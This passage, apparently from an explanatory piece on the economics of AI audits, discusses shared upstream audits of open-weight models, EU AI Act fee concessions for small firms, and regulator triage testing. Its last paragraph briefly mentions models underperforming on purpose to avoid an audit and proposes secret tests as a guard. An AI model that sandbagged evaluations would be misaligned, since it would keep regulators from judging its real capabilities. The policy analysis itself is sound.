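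**Reliance on upstream evidence** could save the most for companies like Small. If 200 companies build on the same open-weight model, a $2 million audit of that model comes to $10,000 per company. Each company's own auditor could then examine only the changes that company had made. But the publisher may see no reason to pay for an audit of a model it gives away, so the 200 companies or a government would have to organise it. The published version of an audit may also leave out details that Small needs. DLA Piper notes that it is not yet clear whether the public reports in Illinois will affect companies that sell tools built on the audited models.

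Small's additional training could also accidentally undo a safeguard that the upstream audit had confirmed, such as a refusal to write malware. Small would have to repeat the relevant tests on its own version, which it can afford if the publisher releases the tests as well as the results.

**The EU's concessions** combine several of these ideas. The AI Act requires fees for assessing high-risk systems to take account of a small company's size, and it lets small companies submit simpler technical documentation. Small companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice can ask the Commission's AI Office for support. But if lower fees mean that a notified body earns less per hour from Small than from Large, it has another reason to serve Small last when assessors are scarce, unless the government makes up the difference.

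A regulator could also use a cheap test to decide who needs an audit. Testing the models of 200 small developers at $10,000 per developer would cost a government institute $2 million, the price of one full audit in the earlier example. The dishwasher company would pass and need no audit, while a company whose model could break into a well-defended network would need one whatever its revenue. The institute would have to keep some tests secret and demand an audit when results looked implausible, to guard against deliberate underperformance.
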